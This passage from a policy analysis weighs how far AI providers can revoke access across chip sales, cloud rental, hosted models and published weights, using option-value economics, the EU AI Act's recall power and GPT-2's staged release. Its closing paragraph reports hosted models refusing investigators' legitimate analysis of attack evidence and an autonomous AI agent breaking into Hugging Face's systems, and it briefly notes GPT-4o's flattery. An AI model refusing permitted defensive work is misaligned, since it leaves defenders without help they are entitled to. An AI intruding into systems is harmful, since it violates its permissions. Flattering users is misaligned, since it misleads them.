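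Newer models also make older ones less important. Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by six months to a year, so a published model soon has competitors. Few people now have a reason to want the original LLaMA. But an old model can still do everything it could when it came out. If it can help someone make a weapon, it becomes less dangerous only when defences improve, not when a newer model gives the same help.

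The strongest argument for openness also compares a release with the tools that already exist. Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, accepts that a developer can't withdraw every copy, but thinks a government should rarely block a release. He would require clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed this threshold, though he expected that one eventually would.

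His second condition matters because developers don't act together. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* points out that in 2025 Anthropic put its Claude Opus 4 under special precautions because it might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published a model with comparable general benchmark scores. Those scores don't measure weapons knowledge, so the two may not have been equally dangerous. Still, if a rival will publish an equivalent model next month, holding one back gains only a month, which could be worthwhile if defenders use the time to repair the flaws the model can exploit.

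Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that judging each release only by what it adds lets small increases in capability accumulate. Suppose developers consider a release acceptable if it is no more than 5% better at some dangerous task than the best open model so far. Ten releases at that limit would make the best open model about 63% better than at the start, although each one followed the rule. A developer therefore also needs an absolute limit. Buytaert's test doesn't supply one, since it compares each model with what people can already get.

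### What an EU recall order could reach

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The power has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply with such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may discuss the problem with the provider and let it offer binding commitments.

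The provider of a hosted model could comply with a recall within minutes. For published weights, compliance depends largely on the meaning of "recall". The Act defines the term for AI systems, which are finished products, but not for the models inside them. Recalling a system means taking measures that aim to get it returned, taken out of service or disabled. If the Commission applies the same definition to models, a publisher could comply by making a serious attempt, even if most copies survived.

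A publisher trying to take back a model's weights would first delete its own download page. It could then ask hosting sites to remove their copies and ask companies known to use the model to stop. Large companies with business in Europe would probably agree, because they have reputations to protect and regulators to answer to. A criminal with a copy on a private computer would ignore the request, and the Commission has little power over users outside Europe. The order would therefore end much of the model's legitimate use in Europe but little of its misuse.

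Altered versions also make enforcement harder. Under the EU's rules, as Tse and colleagues summarise them, someone who significantly changes a model's capabilities, generality or systemic risk becomes the provider of the new version. The Commission might then have to send a separate request to each new provider, some of whom publish under pseudonyms.

An order would be far more effective before publication, and the Act gives the Commission some chance of advance warning. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the criteria for systemic risk, and the Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, or at most about 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations at the chips' full rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. A model trained with that much computation would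 not trigger the automatic notice. The Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it has to learn about them first, and it may not learn about an open-weight model until people have downloaded it.

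## Calculating what the ability to stop is worth

The table compares the four access routes on the six questions.

| Question | Chip sale | Cloud rental | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many users can a revocation reach? | Known customers who want more chips; no installed chip directly | Every account on the provider's own machines | Every account on the operator's servers, and on partners' clouds if they cooperate | People who have not yet downloaded the file, and customers of cooperating hosts |
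| How fast does it work? | At once for new orders, over years for installed chips | Minutes after the decision | Minutes after the decision | Minutes on the publisher's page, days or weeks elsewhere, never for private copies |
| What do the users keep? | The chips and everything made with them | Whatever they copied out, including trained models | Answers, finished software, models trained on the answers | The whole model and any altered versions |
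| How selectively can the provider cut access? | By customer or country, hardly by use | By account, region or type of service | By account, country, function or model version | Hardly at all |
| Who can order it? | The seller or its government | The provider, a court or a government | The operator or a government | The same, with little effect on existing copies |
| What does it take to restore access? | A new delivery and any licence required | Reopening the account, if files and chips are still available | Reopening the accounts | Posting the file again |

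A hosted model does at least as well as the other routes on nearly every row, and published weights do worst on most. This doesn't settle the choice, because the routes may bring different benefits. A company may get more from chips it owns, or from weights it can alter and run in private. A provider can also wait and decide later whether to give anyone access. To compare these choices, it needs some measure of what the ability to stop is worth. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, at first for decisions about forests and canyons.

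### Option value

Cost-benefit analysts used to decide whether to develop wild land by comparing the expected value of developing it with that of preserving it. An expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in an article of the same year, found a bias in this method. An owner who leaves the land wild can still develop it next year, when he knows more about what it is worth, but if he develops it now, he can't undo that when he learns more. The method ignored this difference, so it made development look better than it was.

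Their result, known as the irreversibility effect, is that a choice that cannot be undone should meet a higher bar if more will be learned later. This applies even to someone who has no dislike of risk and cares only about the average outcome. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, stresses that the argument needs a real prospect of learning, because delay gains nothing if it does not reduce the uncertainty.

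Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the same idea for business investment, and their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* brought it to a wide audience. They compared an opportunity to invest to a financial option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives an example. A firm can build a factory for $800 that will make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The firm discounts future money at 10% a year.

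If the firm spends $800 to build now, it can expect sales worth $1,100, a gain of $300. Business schools usually teach that a firm should invest whenever the expected gain is positive, and by that rule the firm would build. But if it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected gain is $386 in today's money. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable on average.

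Pindyck adds that a firm that must invest now or never should go ahead. Irreversibility should affect the firm's decision less when it has less time to delay and when delay costs more. The firm should also build at once if the factory costs less than $642, because it would lose more from a year without sales than it would gain from seeing the price first.

### The value of learning and the value of waiting

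Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that environmental economists and investment theorists had defined the same quantity. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, builds on a 2005 correction by Mensink and Requate to show that the two definitions usually give different numbers. The environmental definition measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait, while the definition from investment theory measures how much better off the decision-maker is for being able to wait at all.

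The factory shows the difference. If the firm waits a year, learns nothing and builds anyway, it gets the same expected $300 a year late, which is worth $273 today. If it learns the price before deciding, waiting is worth $386, so learning is worth about $114 to a firm that waits. But putting off the $300 loses the firm $27, so waiting leaves it only about $86 better off than building now.

Traeger's decision rule uses the larger quantities. The firm should build now only if the gain from doing so, $300, exceeds the value of a postponed factory without learning plus the value of learning, a total of $386. Either definition leads to the right decision if the firm applies it correctly, but the firm would be wrong to treat the $114 as the profit from waiting. A provider can make the same mistake about revocation if it counts all the harm it could prevent and forgets that it could have waited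 instead.

### A two-period calculation

Suppose a developer can give access to a new AI model now or wait one period. Access brings a benefit b in each period. With probability p, the model also does harm d in each period, where d is larger than b. At the end of the first period, everyone learns whether the model is harmful, even if nobody has used it. A discount factor δ weights gains and losses in the second period. If the model proves harmful, the developer revokes access, which prevents a share r of the second period's net loss, d − b.

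In the first period the developer can expect b − pd. In the second, there is a chance of 1 − p that the model is harmless and brings b, and a chance of p that it is harmful and the part of the loss that revocation misses remains. Adding these up gives:

Value of releasing now = b − pd + δ[(1 − p)b − p(1 − r)(d − b)]

A developer that waits gets nothing in the first period, and in the second it releases the model only if it is harmless:

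Value of waiting = δ(1 − p)b

Let b = 1, d = 5, δ = 0.9 and p = 0.15. These numbers illustrate the method and are not estimates for any real AI model. Nobody has reliable figures for p or d.

The first period is then worth 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 on average. If revocation works perfectly (r = 1), the second period adds 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, for a total of 1.015. If revocation is impossible (r = 0), the developer must subtract the expected later loss, 0.9 × 0.15 × 4 = 0.54, which leaves 0.475. Waiting is worth 0.765.

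The irrevocable release does more good than harm on average, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the developer would do better to wait. The fully revocable release beats waiting. The two choices are equally good when r = 1 − (b − pd) / [δp(d − b)], which here is 1 − 0.25/0.54, or about 0.54. (It is a coincidence that the expected later loss is also 0.54.)

The break-even share depends heavily on the probability of harm.

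| Probability of harm (p) | Irrevocable release (r = 0) | Fully revocable release (r = 1) | Waiting | Share r at which release equals waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.950 | 1.310 | 0.810 | None needed; release is better at any r |
| 0.12 | 0.760 | 1.192 | 0.792 | 0.07 |
| 0.15 | 0.475 | 1.015 | 0.765 | 0.54 |
| 0.18 | 0.190 | 0.838 | 0.738 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | −0.475 | 0.425 | 0.675 | None is enough; waiting is better at any r |

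With these values of b, d and δ, reversibility affects whether the developer should release the model or wait only if p is between about 0.12 and 0.20. Below that range, the developer should release the model even if it can never take it back. Above it, the developer should wait even with a perfect ability to stop afterwards, because the harm expected in the first period outweighs the benefit.

The value of the ability to stop also depends on whether the developer can wait. If it must release now, perhaps because of a contract, full revocability raises the value of the release from 0.475 to 1.015, a gain of 0.54. If it can wait, it would never choose the irrevocable release, so full revocability raises the value of its best choice from 0.765 to 1.015, a gain of only 0.25. This is the difference Traeger describes, and it limits what the developer should pay for a revocable route.

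### What the recoverable share is made of

Revoking access prevents harm only if somebody notices the harm, somebody decides to act, the revocation reaches the users causing the harm, and much of the harm is still to come. The recoverable share, r, is therefore roughly the product of four numbers. Suppose the provider has a 0.9 chance of noticing and a 0.8 chance of then acting, the revocation reaches 0.9 of the users, and 0.95 of the later harm is still ahead. Each number is high, but r is only 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.62.

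With this r, the release in the example is worth 0.807, slightly more than the 0.765 from waiting. If the revocation reached 75% of users instead of 90%, r would fall to 0.51 and waiting would be better. A provider's claim that it can shut off access in minutes covers only part of one of the four factors.

The chance of noticing misuse depends on what the provider can see. The operator of a hosted model sees every request, but a request may reveal little, as Liam Porr's blog posts showed. Microsoft learned from journalists what an Israeli intelligence unit was storing on its cloud. A provider that publishes a model's weights can't see what people do with their own copies.

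The chance that the provider will act is easy to overestimate, because acting usually loses it money or goodwill. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within a week when users complained. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, cites a warning from management research that a series of decisions is not automatically an option. To have an option, the decision-maker needs a credible right to change course, a limit on its losses and a real decision to make later. A contract clause that lets the provider suspend a customer formally meets the first condition, but it adds almost nothing to r if the customer is so important that the provider would never use it.

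The third factor should be the share of harm caused by the users a revocation reaches, not the share of users it reaches. Suppose a revocation reaches 90% of users, but the other 10%, hidden behind resellers and false names, cause half the harm. The factor is then 0.5, and r falls to 0.34. The provider can multiply the four numbers only if it estimates each one given the earlier ones. It should therefore estimate the third factor for the cases it has noticed, since someone who hides well from detection probably also hides well from a ban.

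The last factor depends on how soon the revocation takes effect. If the second period is a year and the harm is spread evenly over it, a factor of 0.95 means the revocation takes effect after about 18 days. If it takes three months, the factor is 0.75 and r is 0.49. For a customer who rents chips to train a model, the factor can fall to near zero in an afternoon, when the finished weights leave the data centre.

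This breakdown also helps a provider decide what to improve. Eliminating the 18-day delay would raise r from 0.62 to 0.65. Raising the chance of acting from 0.8 to 0.9 would instead raise r to 0.69, and the provider could do this by, for example, agreeing in advance who decides and on what evidence.

### Blunt and selective revocations

The product of four factors assumes that revocation ends useful and harmful use in equal proportion. A recall of published weights would probably end a larger share of the useful use. Suppose a model brings a benefit of 1 and does harm of 5 per period, and a recall order ends 90% of the useful activity but only 20% of the misuse. The order prevents harm of 1.0 and destroys benefits of 0.9. The net gain is 0.1 out of a possible 4, so r is 0.025. If the order ended only 10% of the misuse, it would do more damage than good.

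An operator that can tell harmful use from useful use does far better. If it stops 80% of the harm and leaves the useful activity alone, it prevents harm of 4, which is the entire net loss, so r is 1 even though it misses some offenders. Selectivity can therefore matter as much as reach. This favors hosted models over cloud rental, where the provider usually doesn't know what the customer is running.

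The same figures give a rough estimate of how much extra benefit would justify publishing weights. If people can do more with weights of their own, the benefit per period, b, is larger for published weights than for a hosted model. Suppose the harm is the same either way and the hosted model's r is 0.62. For immediate publication to be as good as immediate hosting, its b would have to be about 17% larger. But a developer could also wait a period and publish only if the model proved harmless. To match that option, immediate publication would need a b about 26% larger than the hosted model's. Some users, such as hospitals that can't send patient data to an outside company, might well gain that much, but people who mainly want a chatbot seem less likely to.

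### When the prospect of learning does not favour caution

In the two-period example, the prospect of learning always favours waiting over an irrevocable release. It adds 0.54 to the value of waiting and only 0.54 × r to the value of releasing now. This is partly because the developer has an all-or-nothing choice. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) credits Arrow, Fisher and Henry with proving that the irreversibility effect holds for such choices. Publishing a given set of weights is one of them, because the developer either publishes the weights or doesn't. The effect can fail when the choice is a matter of degree, such as how many chips to sell or how many customers to admit.

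The economist Larry Epstein published the best-known exceptions to the irreversibility effect in 1980. In one, a person divides her wealth among three periods and will learn, before the second, what return her later savings will earn. If she cares a great deal about steady consumption, the prospect of learning this makes her save less now, because better information will let her manage the later periods well and so she can afford to spend more today. Under the irreversibility effect, she would save more, because saving more now keeps more choices open.

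Epstein's other exception is a firm that must choose its machinery before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price may lead it to buy either more machinery or less, depending on how easily workers can replace machines. Narain and colleagues reply that this is not an exception. If workers are a poor replacement for machines, a firm with more machines can produce a wider range of quantities, so the larger purchase is the flexible one. They consider the remaining exceptions special cases that are probably unimportant in practice.

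Their reply saves the principle but makes it harder to apply, because one must first work out which choice keeps more options open. This is not obvious for chip exports, since refusing to sell can push buyers towards hardware made in their own country, so both supporters and opponents of the sales can claim to be preserving flexibility.

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, are more sceptical than Narain and colleagues. The classic models treat reversal as either free or impossible. When Salanié and Treich instead assumed a cost that rises gradually, they found that the prospect of better information could shift the first decision either way, and concluded that the effect is generally ambiguous. They reason that someone who expects to be well informed will make fewer mistakes later, and so can accept a choice today that would make each mistake more costly.

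Attitudes to risk can also reverse the result. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a product that may prove toxic. They found that expected scientific progress is a reason to use less of it now only if people's "prudence", roughly how strongly they prepare for risks they can't avoid, is more than twice their aversion to risk. They call this condition restrictive but plausible. With the utility function economists use most often, it requires a coefficient of relative risk aversion below 1, and many economists assume a higher one.

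For published weights, these exceptions matter little, because the choice is all or nothing and reversal is practically impossible. They matter more for chip sales and cloud contracts, where a provider chooses an amount and can reverse part of it at a price. To justify restraint there, the provider has to say what it expects to learn and what it would then do differently, not just that it will know more next year. It also has to ask whether it can learn this without giving anyone access, since Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* considers the opposite case, in which only an irreversible commitment brings new information.

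### Losses that withholding makes permanent

The two-period calculation counts the benefit that people miss in the first period if the developer waits, but not losses that continue afterwards. For example, if attackers use the delay to steal records through software flaws that the model would have helped defenders find, releasing the model later will not undo the theft.

*Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, by Saphores and Carr, examines a similar conflict. A pollutant such as carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But a power company can't recover what it spends on equipment to cut them, so there is also a reason to wait. When uncertainty about the amount of pollution is small, Saphores and Carr find no simple irreversibility effect, because the two kinds of irreversibility have opposite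 effects. They find that emissions should be cut at once if the uncertainty is large enough.

If waiting in the example also causes a permanent loss of 0.1, the value of waiting falls from 0.765 to 0.665 and the break-even r falls from 0.54 to 0.35. If the loss is 0.29, less than a third of one period's benefit, an irrevocable release is as good as waiting. A fairly small permanent loss can therefore remove the advantage of waiting, so a developer that wants to publish has a reason to claim that waiting would cause one.

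Almost anyone can claim that a loss is irreversible. As Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, every loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. A month without a useful model can't be recovered, and neither can a month of extra fraud. Anyone who argues from irreversibility should therefore say how large the loss is and how long it will last. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far the effects would fade once people stopped sustaining them and how far someone could actively undo them. It also warns that delay sometimes means missing an opportunity altogether.

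Competition is the reason AI companies most often give for not waiting. Pindyck accepts that a firm may have to invest quickly to keep a rival out of its market. But if the rival's service is equally useful and safe, the public loses little when the developer loses sales, so a government judging the release should leave most of those lost sales out of the calculation. If the rival would publish the weights of an equally dangerous model anyway, waiting is worth less than the formula implies.

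### Harm that is complete before anyone can stop it

The example spreads harm evenly over two periods, and revocation can prevent only the harm in the second. Even with r = 1, the developer has to accept the expected harm of 0.75 in the first period. Some harms are less evenly spread. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, most of the damage may follow from a single conversation, and closing the account afterwards would not prevent that damage.

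Suppose there is an additional probability q of a sudden disaster of size H in the first period, and that a developer that waited would discover the danger and avoid it. This lowers the expected value of releasing now by qH, whatever the value of r. With perfect revocation, releasing now was better than waiting by 0.25, so a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster 250 times as large as one period's benefit removes the advantage. With r = 0.62, the advantage is only 0.042, and the same chance of a disaster 42 times as large as one period's benefit removes it.

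Such small probabilities are hard to measure. Finding no problem in 1,000 trials doesn't show whether the risk is one in 2,000 or one in 20,000, yet the choice may depend on which it is. The OECD points out that waiting can still help when the probabilities are unknown, but only if the delay reveals something about them.

Comparing expected values can also stop being useful when the possible harm is very large. In one of Saphores and Carr's two models, the expected damage becomes infinite once the pollutant's volatility passes a certain level, so any positive chance of reducing the damage appears to justify any expense. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* lists a limit on losses as one of the conditions for a real option, and a release that could cause a catastrophe within hours does not meet it.

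A hosted model may still be safer than published weights against sudden harms, because its operator can screen requests and refuse the dangerous ones before the model answers. This screening is prevention, so it lowers p, q or d instead of raising r. An operator should not count it twice, once as a filter that makes disaster unlikely and again as the ability to withdraw the model after a disaster.

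### How much depends on the estimates

Small changes in the assumed harm, d, can matter more than large differences in reversibility. If d is 4 instead of 5 and nothing else changes, the break-even r falls from 0.54 to 0.01, and the developer can release almost without regard to reversibility. If d is 6, the break-even r rises to 0.85, which few providers could achieve. A developer that has only guessed at the harm may therefore gain more from estimating it carefully than from spending months improving its shut-off system.

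Evidence from environmental economics also suggests that option value is sometimes the smaller issue. According to the OECD, a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty and irreversibility justified preserving more forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, by contrast, the value people placed on being able to learn for another year before committing came to more than 75% of what they would pay for cleaner water. The survey had only 158 respondents and asked a hypothetical question, which weakens this evidence. Neither study is a guide to the figures for AI.

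The result also depends on whose harm the calculation includes. *Real Option AI* (2025) models an AI company's releases as a series of options that the company uses to maximize its own benefit while it builds a reputation. In the model, the company stays quiet for long periods, then issues bursts of easily reversed patches, and more rarely makes a change that is harder to take back. A company could follow this policy perfectly and still release too much too early, because people outside the company bear part of the harm.

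Suppose the developer in the example receives the whole benefit but bears only 40% of the harm, so that d is 2 for the developer and 5 for everyone together. An irrevocable release now is worth 1.33 to the developer and 0.475 to everyone together, while waiting is worth 0.765 in both cases. The developer would therefore publish at once, although waiting would be better for everyone together. With immediate release, a perfect ability to stop would be worth only 0.135 to the developer, compared with 0.54 to everyone together.

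## Deciding how fast and in what order to widen access

The two-period calculation assumed that everyone learns at the end of the first period whether the model is harmful, even if nobody has used it. If that assumption holds, a provider has a good reason to wait. But if people discover the harm only by using the model, a provider that waits will know no more next year than it does now. Economists have modelled both cases, and their advice about speed depends on which one applies.

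### When time reveals the harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If so, the disaster arrives at a random time, and each year without one makes people a little more confident that none is coming. After a disaster, every sector would like to switch back, but some can't. Schools, for example, may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear they harm learning.

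Before any disaster, a sector should adopt the new technology if

N − O > pλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (D − N)/(ρ − h)]

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, and D is the yearly damage its use of the new one would do after a disaster. p is the probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the chance that it arrives in a given year if one is coming, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back once it arrives. The discount rate is ρ, and the old technology improves at rate g and the new one at rate h. Dividing by ρ − g or ρ − h converts a yearly amount into the present value of all future years.

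The left side is this year's gain from switching. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and traps the sector, multiplied by what the sector would then lose. That loss is the old technology's future output plus the amount by which future damage exceeds the new technology's output.

In the paper's illustration, p starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, and η is 0.5. The discount rate is 4%, and the old and new technologies improve by 2% and 2.6% a year. After 20 years without a disaster, p has fallen to about 8% and the new technology produces 1.13 for every 1 from the old. A sector where the damage would be twice the new technology's output would gain 0.13 by switching, but its expected loss would be 0.27, so it should wait. If η, its chance of being trapped, were below about 23%, it should switch.

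Sectors with less potential damage should adopt first, and adoption should start slowly and then speed up. With these numbers, no sector adopts for about 18 years, then 3% have adopted by year 20, 29% by year 30, and all of them soon after year 40. But if η, the chance of being unable to switch back, is 0.1 instead of 0.5, 78% have adopted by year 20. The quantity 1 − η has much the same effect here as the recoverable share r had in the two-period calculation.

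In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster progress can make slower adoption optimal. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, only 14% of sectors should have adopted it by year 30, and full adoption should take almost 60 years. This is because they assume that damage grows in proportion to the technology's capability, so a sector that cannot switch back loses more. When the damage is small compared with output, faster progress makes faster adoption optimal.

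Unregulated companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage, and they may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media platform might profit from AI-written disinformation that damages a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on this by barring the most dangerous sectors from using AI until a set date and leaving the others free to adopt it. An AI provider could similarly open a model's ordinary functions first and its hacking or biology functions later.

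The decades in this example depend on guesses about the damage and about how soon a disaster would become apparent, so they are not a timetable. A more basic weakness is the model's assumption that people learn about misuse at the same rate however few of them use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. They acknowledge that people might also learn something from early adoption.

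### When use reveals the harm

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) builds its model on that possibility. As in the two-period calculation, access brings a benefit b per period, and with probability p it also does harm d. But the provider chooses what share x of potential users to admit in the first period. If access is harmful, the chance of discovering this by the end of the period is also x, so the provider has to admit some users to discover the harm.

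With the earlier numbers (b = 1, d = 5, δ = 0.9 and p = 0.15), a provider that can fully reverse access should admit everyone at once. Each additional user brings a benefit on average and makes it more likely that people will discover any harm in time. The total value is 1.015, the same as for the fully revocable release earlier.

Admitting everyone can be right even when the provider expects a loss in the first period. The condition is p ≤ (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). Here the threshold is 0.32, although the first period breaks even only at p = 0.2. (The January 2024 draft prints the denominator as d − δb, which would give 0.46, but its algebra leads to the plus sign.) At p = 0.25, immediate revocable access is worth 0.425. The provider should wait if time alone would reveal the harm, since waiting is then worth 0.675, but should go ahead if only use would reveal it, since waiting is then worth nothing.

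If the provider can't reverse access, early users remain exposed even after everyone knows the model is harmful. Learning then helps only the users it has held back. The total value is

(x + δ)(b − pd) + δp(d − b)x(1 − x)

The last term is the value of learning. The provider discovers the harm with probability x and can then protect the remaining share, 1 − x. The total is highest at x = ½ + (b − pd)/[2δp(d − b)], which is 0.73. (The draft's formula gives 1.03, an impossible share, and doesn't follow from the quantity being maximised.) Admitting 73% of users is worth 0.514, compared with 0.475 for admitting everyone and 0.225 for admitting no one until the second period. Giving everyone irrevocable access at once is best only if p is below about 0.116.

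A government licensing chip exports could follow this advice by approving 73% of the chips now and deciding on the rest later. A developer can't publish weights to only part of the world, so it has to get its information from some other form of access before it publishes them.

OpenAI's Sam Altman agrees with Gans that we learn about AI's risks by releasing it. In an interview that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles quote in their work on AI regulation, he says the only way to deal with the risks is "to ship product and learn". This is true of some harms. For example, ordinary conversations exposed GPT-4o's flattery within three days. Gans also points out that laboratory tests can miss how people change their behaviour in response to AI. A test may show that a program writes good essays, but not whether students who have it stop trying.

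But a developer can test in a laboratory whether a model helps people make weapons, and releasing the model to find out would be reckless. Gans finds that when such testing is possible and access is reversible, the prospect of learning is no reason to widen access faster or slower. A provider therefore has to work out how it will learn about each harm before it decides how fast to widen access to each function of the model.

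### How many people a trial needs

In Gans's model, the best choice under reversible access is to admit everyone or no one. Yet *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a commentary for a general audience, recommends small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage. The model gives little reason to run them because the chance of discovery rises in proportion to the number of users. If the first few users reveal the most, a small trial is much better. Suppose 1% of users were enough to reveal the harm for certain. At p = 0.25, the expected first-period loss would fall from 0.25 to 0.0025, and the total value would rise from 0.425 to about 0.67.

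Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, work out how large such a trial should be. They suppose that a trial with κ users is certain to produce useful information, and that a trial with m users does so with probability (m/κ)^α. The smaller α is, the more the first users reveal. The best size is

m = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

N is the number of potential users. Λ is the ratio of the expected benefit per person of an informed decision later to the expected net harm from admitting one more tester now. Suppose there are a million potential users, a trial of 10,000 would be certain to produce information, α is 0.5 and Λ is 0.01. The best trial then has 2,500 users and a 50% chance of producing information. If the expected net harm per tester doubled, Λ would halve and the best trial would have 625 users.

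The trial is part of a two-stage rule for regulators. In the first stage, the regulator allows general release if the expected benefit to users is at least as great as the expected harm to everyone. Otherwise, it orders a trial and decides how large the trial should be. In the second stage, it uses the results to approve the model or order its withdrawal. If nobody can reverse the initial release, the rule reduces to a single yes-or-no decision, because the regulator could not act on what it learned.

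A tax on harm would do little to deter developers if, as Guerreiro and colleagues assume, they are more optimistic than the rest of society and so don't expect the harm being taxed. A regulator could charge optimists a higher fee in advance, but it can't observe what developers believe, and they would pretend to be pessimists to lower the fee. Setting the size of the trial directly avoids this problem, provided the regulator's own estimates are sound.

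The number of testers needed depends on how rare the harm is. If one user in 100,000 would do serious damage, a trial with 10,000 random users has about a 10% chance of including such a person. A trial with 300,000 has a 95% chance. Vetted testers are also not a random sample, since vetting is meant to keep criminals out. A trial among hospitals and universities may show whether a model makes mistakes, but it reveals little about what fraudsters would do with it.

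### What a quiet trial proves

In all these models, the absence of bad news counts as good news, though it may be very weak evidence. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, two months without a disaster lower its probability only from 20% to 19.9%.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows how a company can be misled by what it learns as it expands. If the harm would come from a single extreme event, such as a pandemic or a market crash, each month without one makes the company a little more confident. Because the company is already more willing than society to take risks, this growing confidence can keep it expanding long after a cautious regulator would have stopped. In the worst case, society ends up worse off than if the company had learned nothing. The paper recommends a cap that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in, with no tax on growth below the cap.

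Finding no harm in a trial is also weak evidence of safety if the monitors were unlikely to detect it. Suppose p is 0.2 and the provider's monitors have a 90% chance of detecting the harm during the trial if it exists. If they find nothing, p falls to about 0.024. If their chance of detecting it is only 45%, p falls to about 0.12. With the earlier b, d and δ, giving everyone irrevocable access is justified only if p is below 0.116, so the provider could justify publishing the weights in the first case but not quite in the second. A provider can estimate its monitors' chance of detecting harm by having testers plant misuse and measuring what share of it the monitors catch.

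### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI tried a staged release with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. The company worried that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions, with about 124 million weights. It published larger versions in May and August. The largest, with about 1.5 billion weights, followed 264 days after the announcement, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then.

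OpenAI could not undo any step, only pause before the next one. Studying the smaller versions was also of limited use, because a larger model may have abilities that they lack. OpenAI lost little by being cautious, and GPT-2's text was not dangerous enough for the weakness of this approach to matter.

The delay also protected people for less time than OpenAI intended. In August, about two and a half months before OpenAI released the largest version, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy, which someone determined to misuse GPT-2 could have used.

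Developers now rarely take so long. According to Commey, Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI published the weights of Llama 3.1, R1 and gpt-oss on the day they announced each model. The Chinese company Moonshot offered its Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. That would have been enough time to notice a problem like GPT-4o's flattery, but not a harm that takes months to appear.

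### Whom withholding delays

Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a comparable one. Commey models three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign one. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software, want the same capability so they can find and repair flaws, but they have fewer ways to get it. Casual attackers mostly won't use the model unless someone makes it easy to use.

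If the developer withholds its model, each group finds a substitute at some average rate per year. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. At those rates, attackers have a 61% chance of having found one within a year, and defenders have a 50% chance. Withholding gives attackers a head start whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

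Publishing the weights immediately would raise a defender's chance of having the capability a year later by 50 percentage points, a sophisticated attacker's by 39, and a casual attacker's by nearly 100. The larger gain for defenders than for sophisticated attackers doesn't make release the better choice. Whether release helps depends on how much damage casual attackers would do and whether defenders would use their access to make working repairs. Safeguards that experts can remove may still be useful because they stop some non-experts.

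Commey compares four policies: hosted-only access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with almost no safeguards. Early access for defenders does best with the baseline numbers. Across the 2,048 combinations of assumptions Commey tried, each policy is sometimes best, and immediate publication with safeguards is best most often, in 44% of them. These percentages are weak evidence about the real world because they depend on which assumptions Commey allowed. Widening the ranges from the narrowest set to the widest raised the share of combinations in which hosted-only access is best from 8% to 32%.

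An attack on Hugging Face, disclosed in July 2026, shows that controls can delay defenders. An autonomous AI agent had broken into the company's systems. When investigators asked commercial hosted models to analyse the attack, the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The investigators finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it gives providers a reason to arrange emergency access for defenders in advance.

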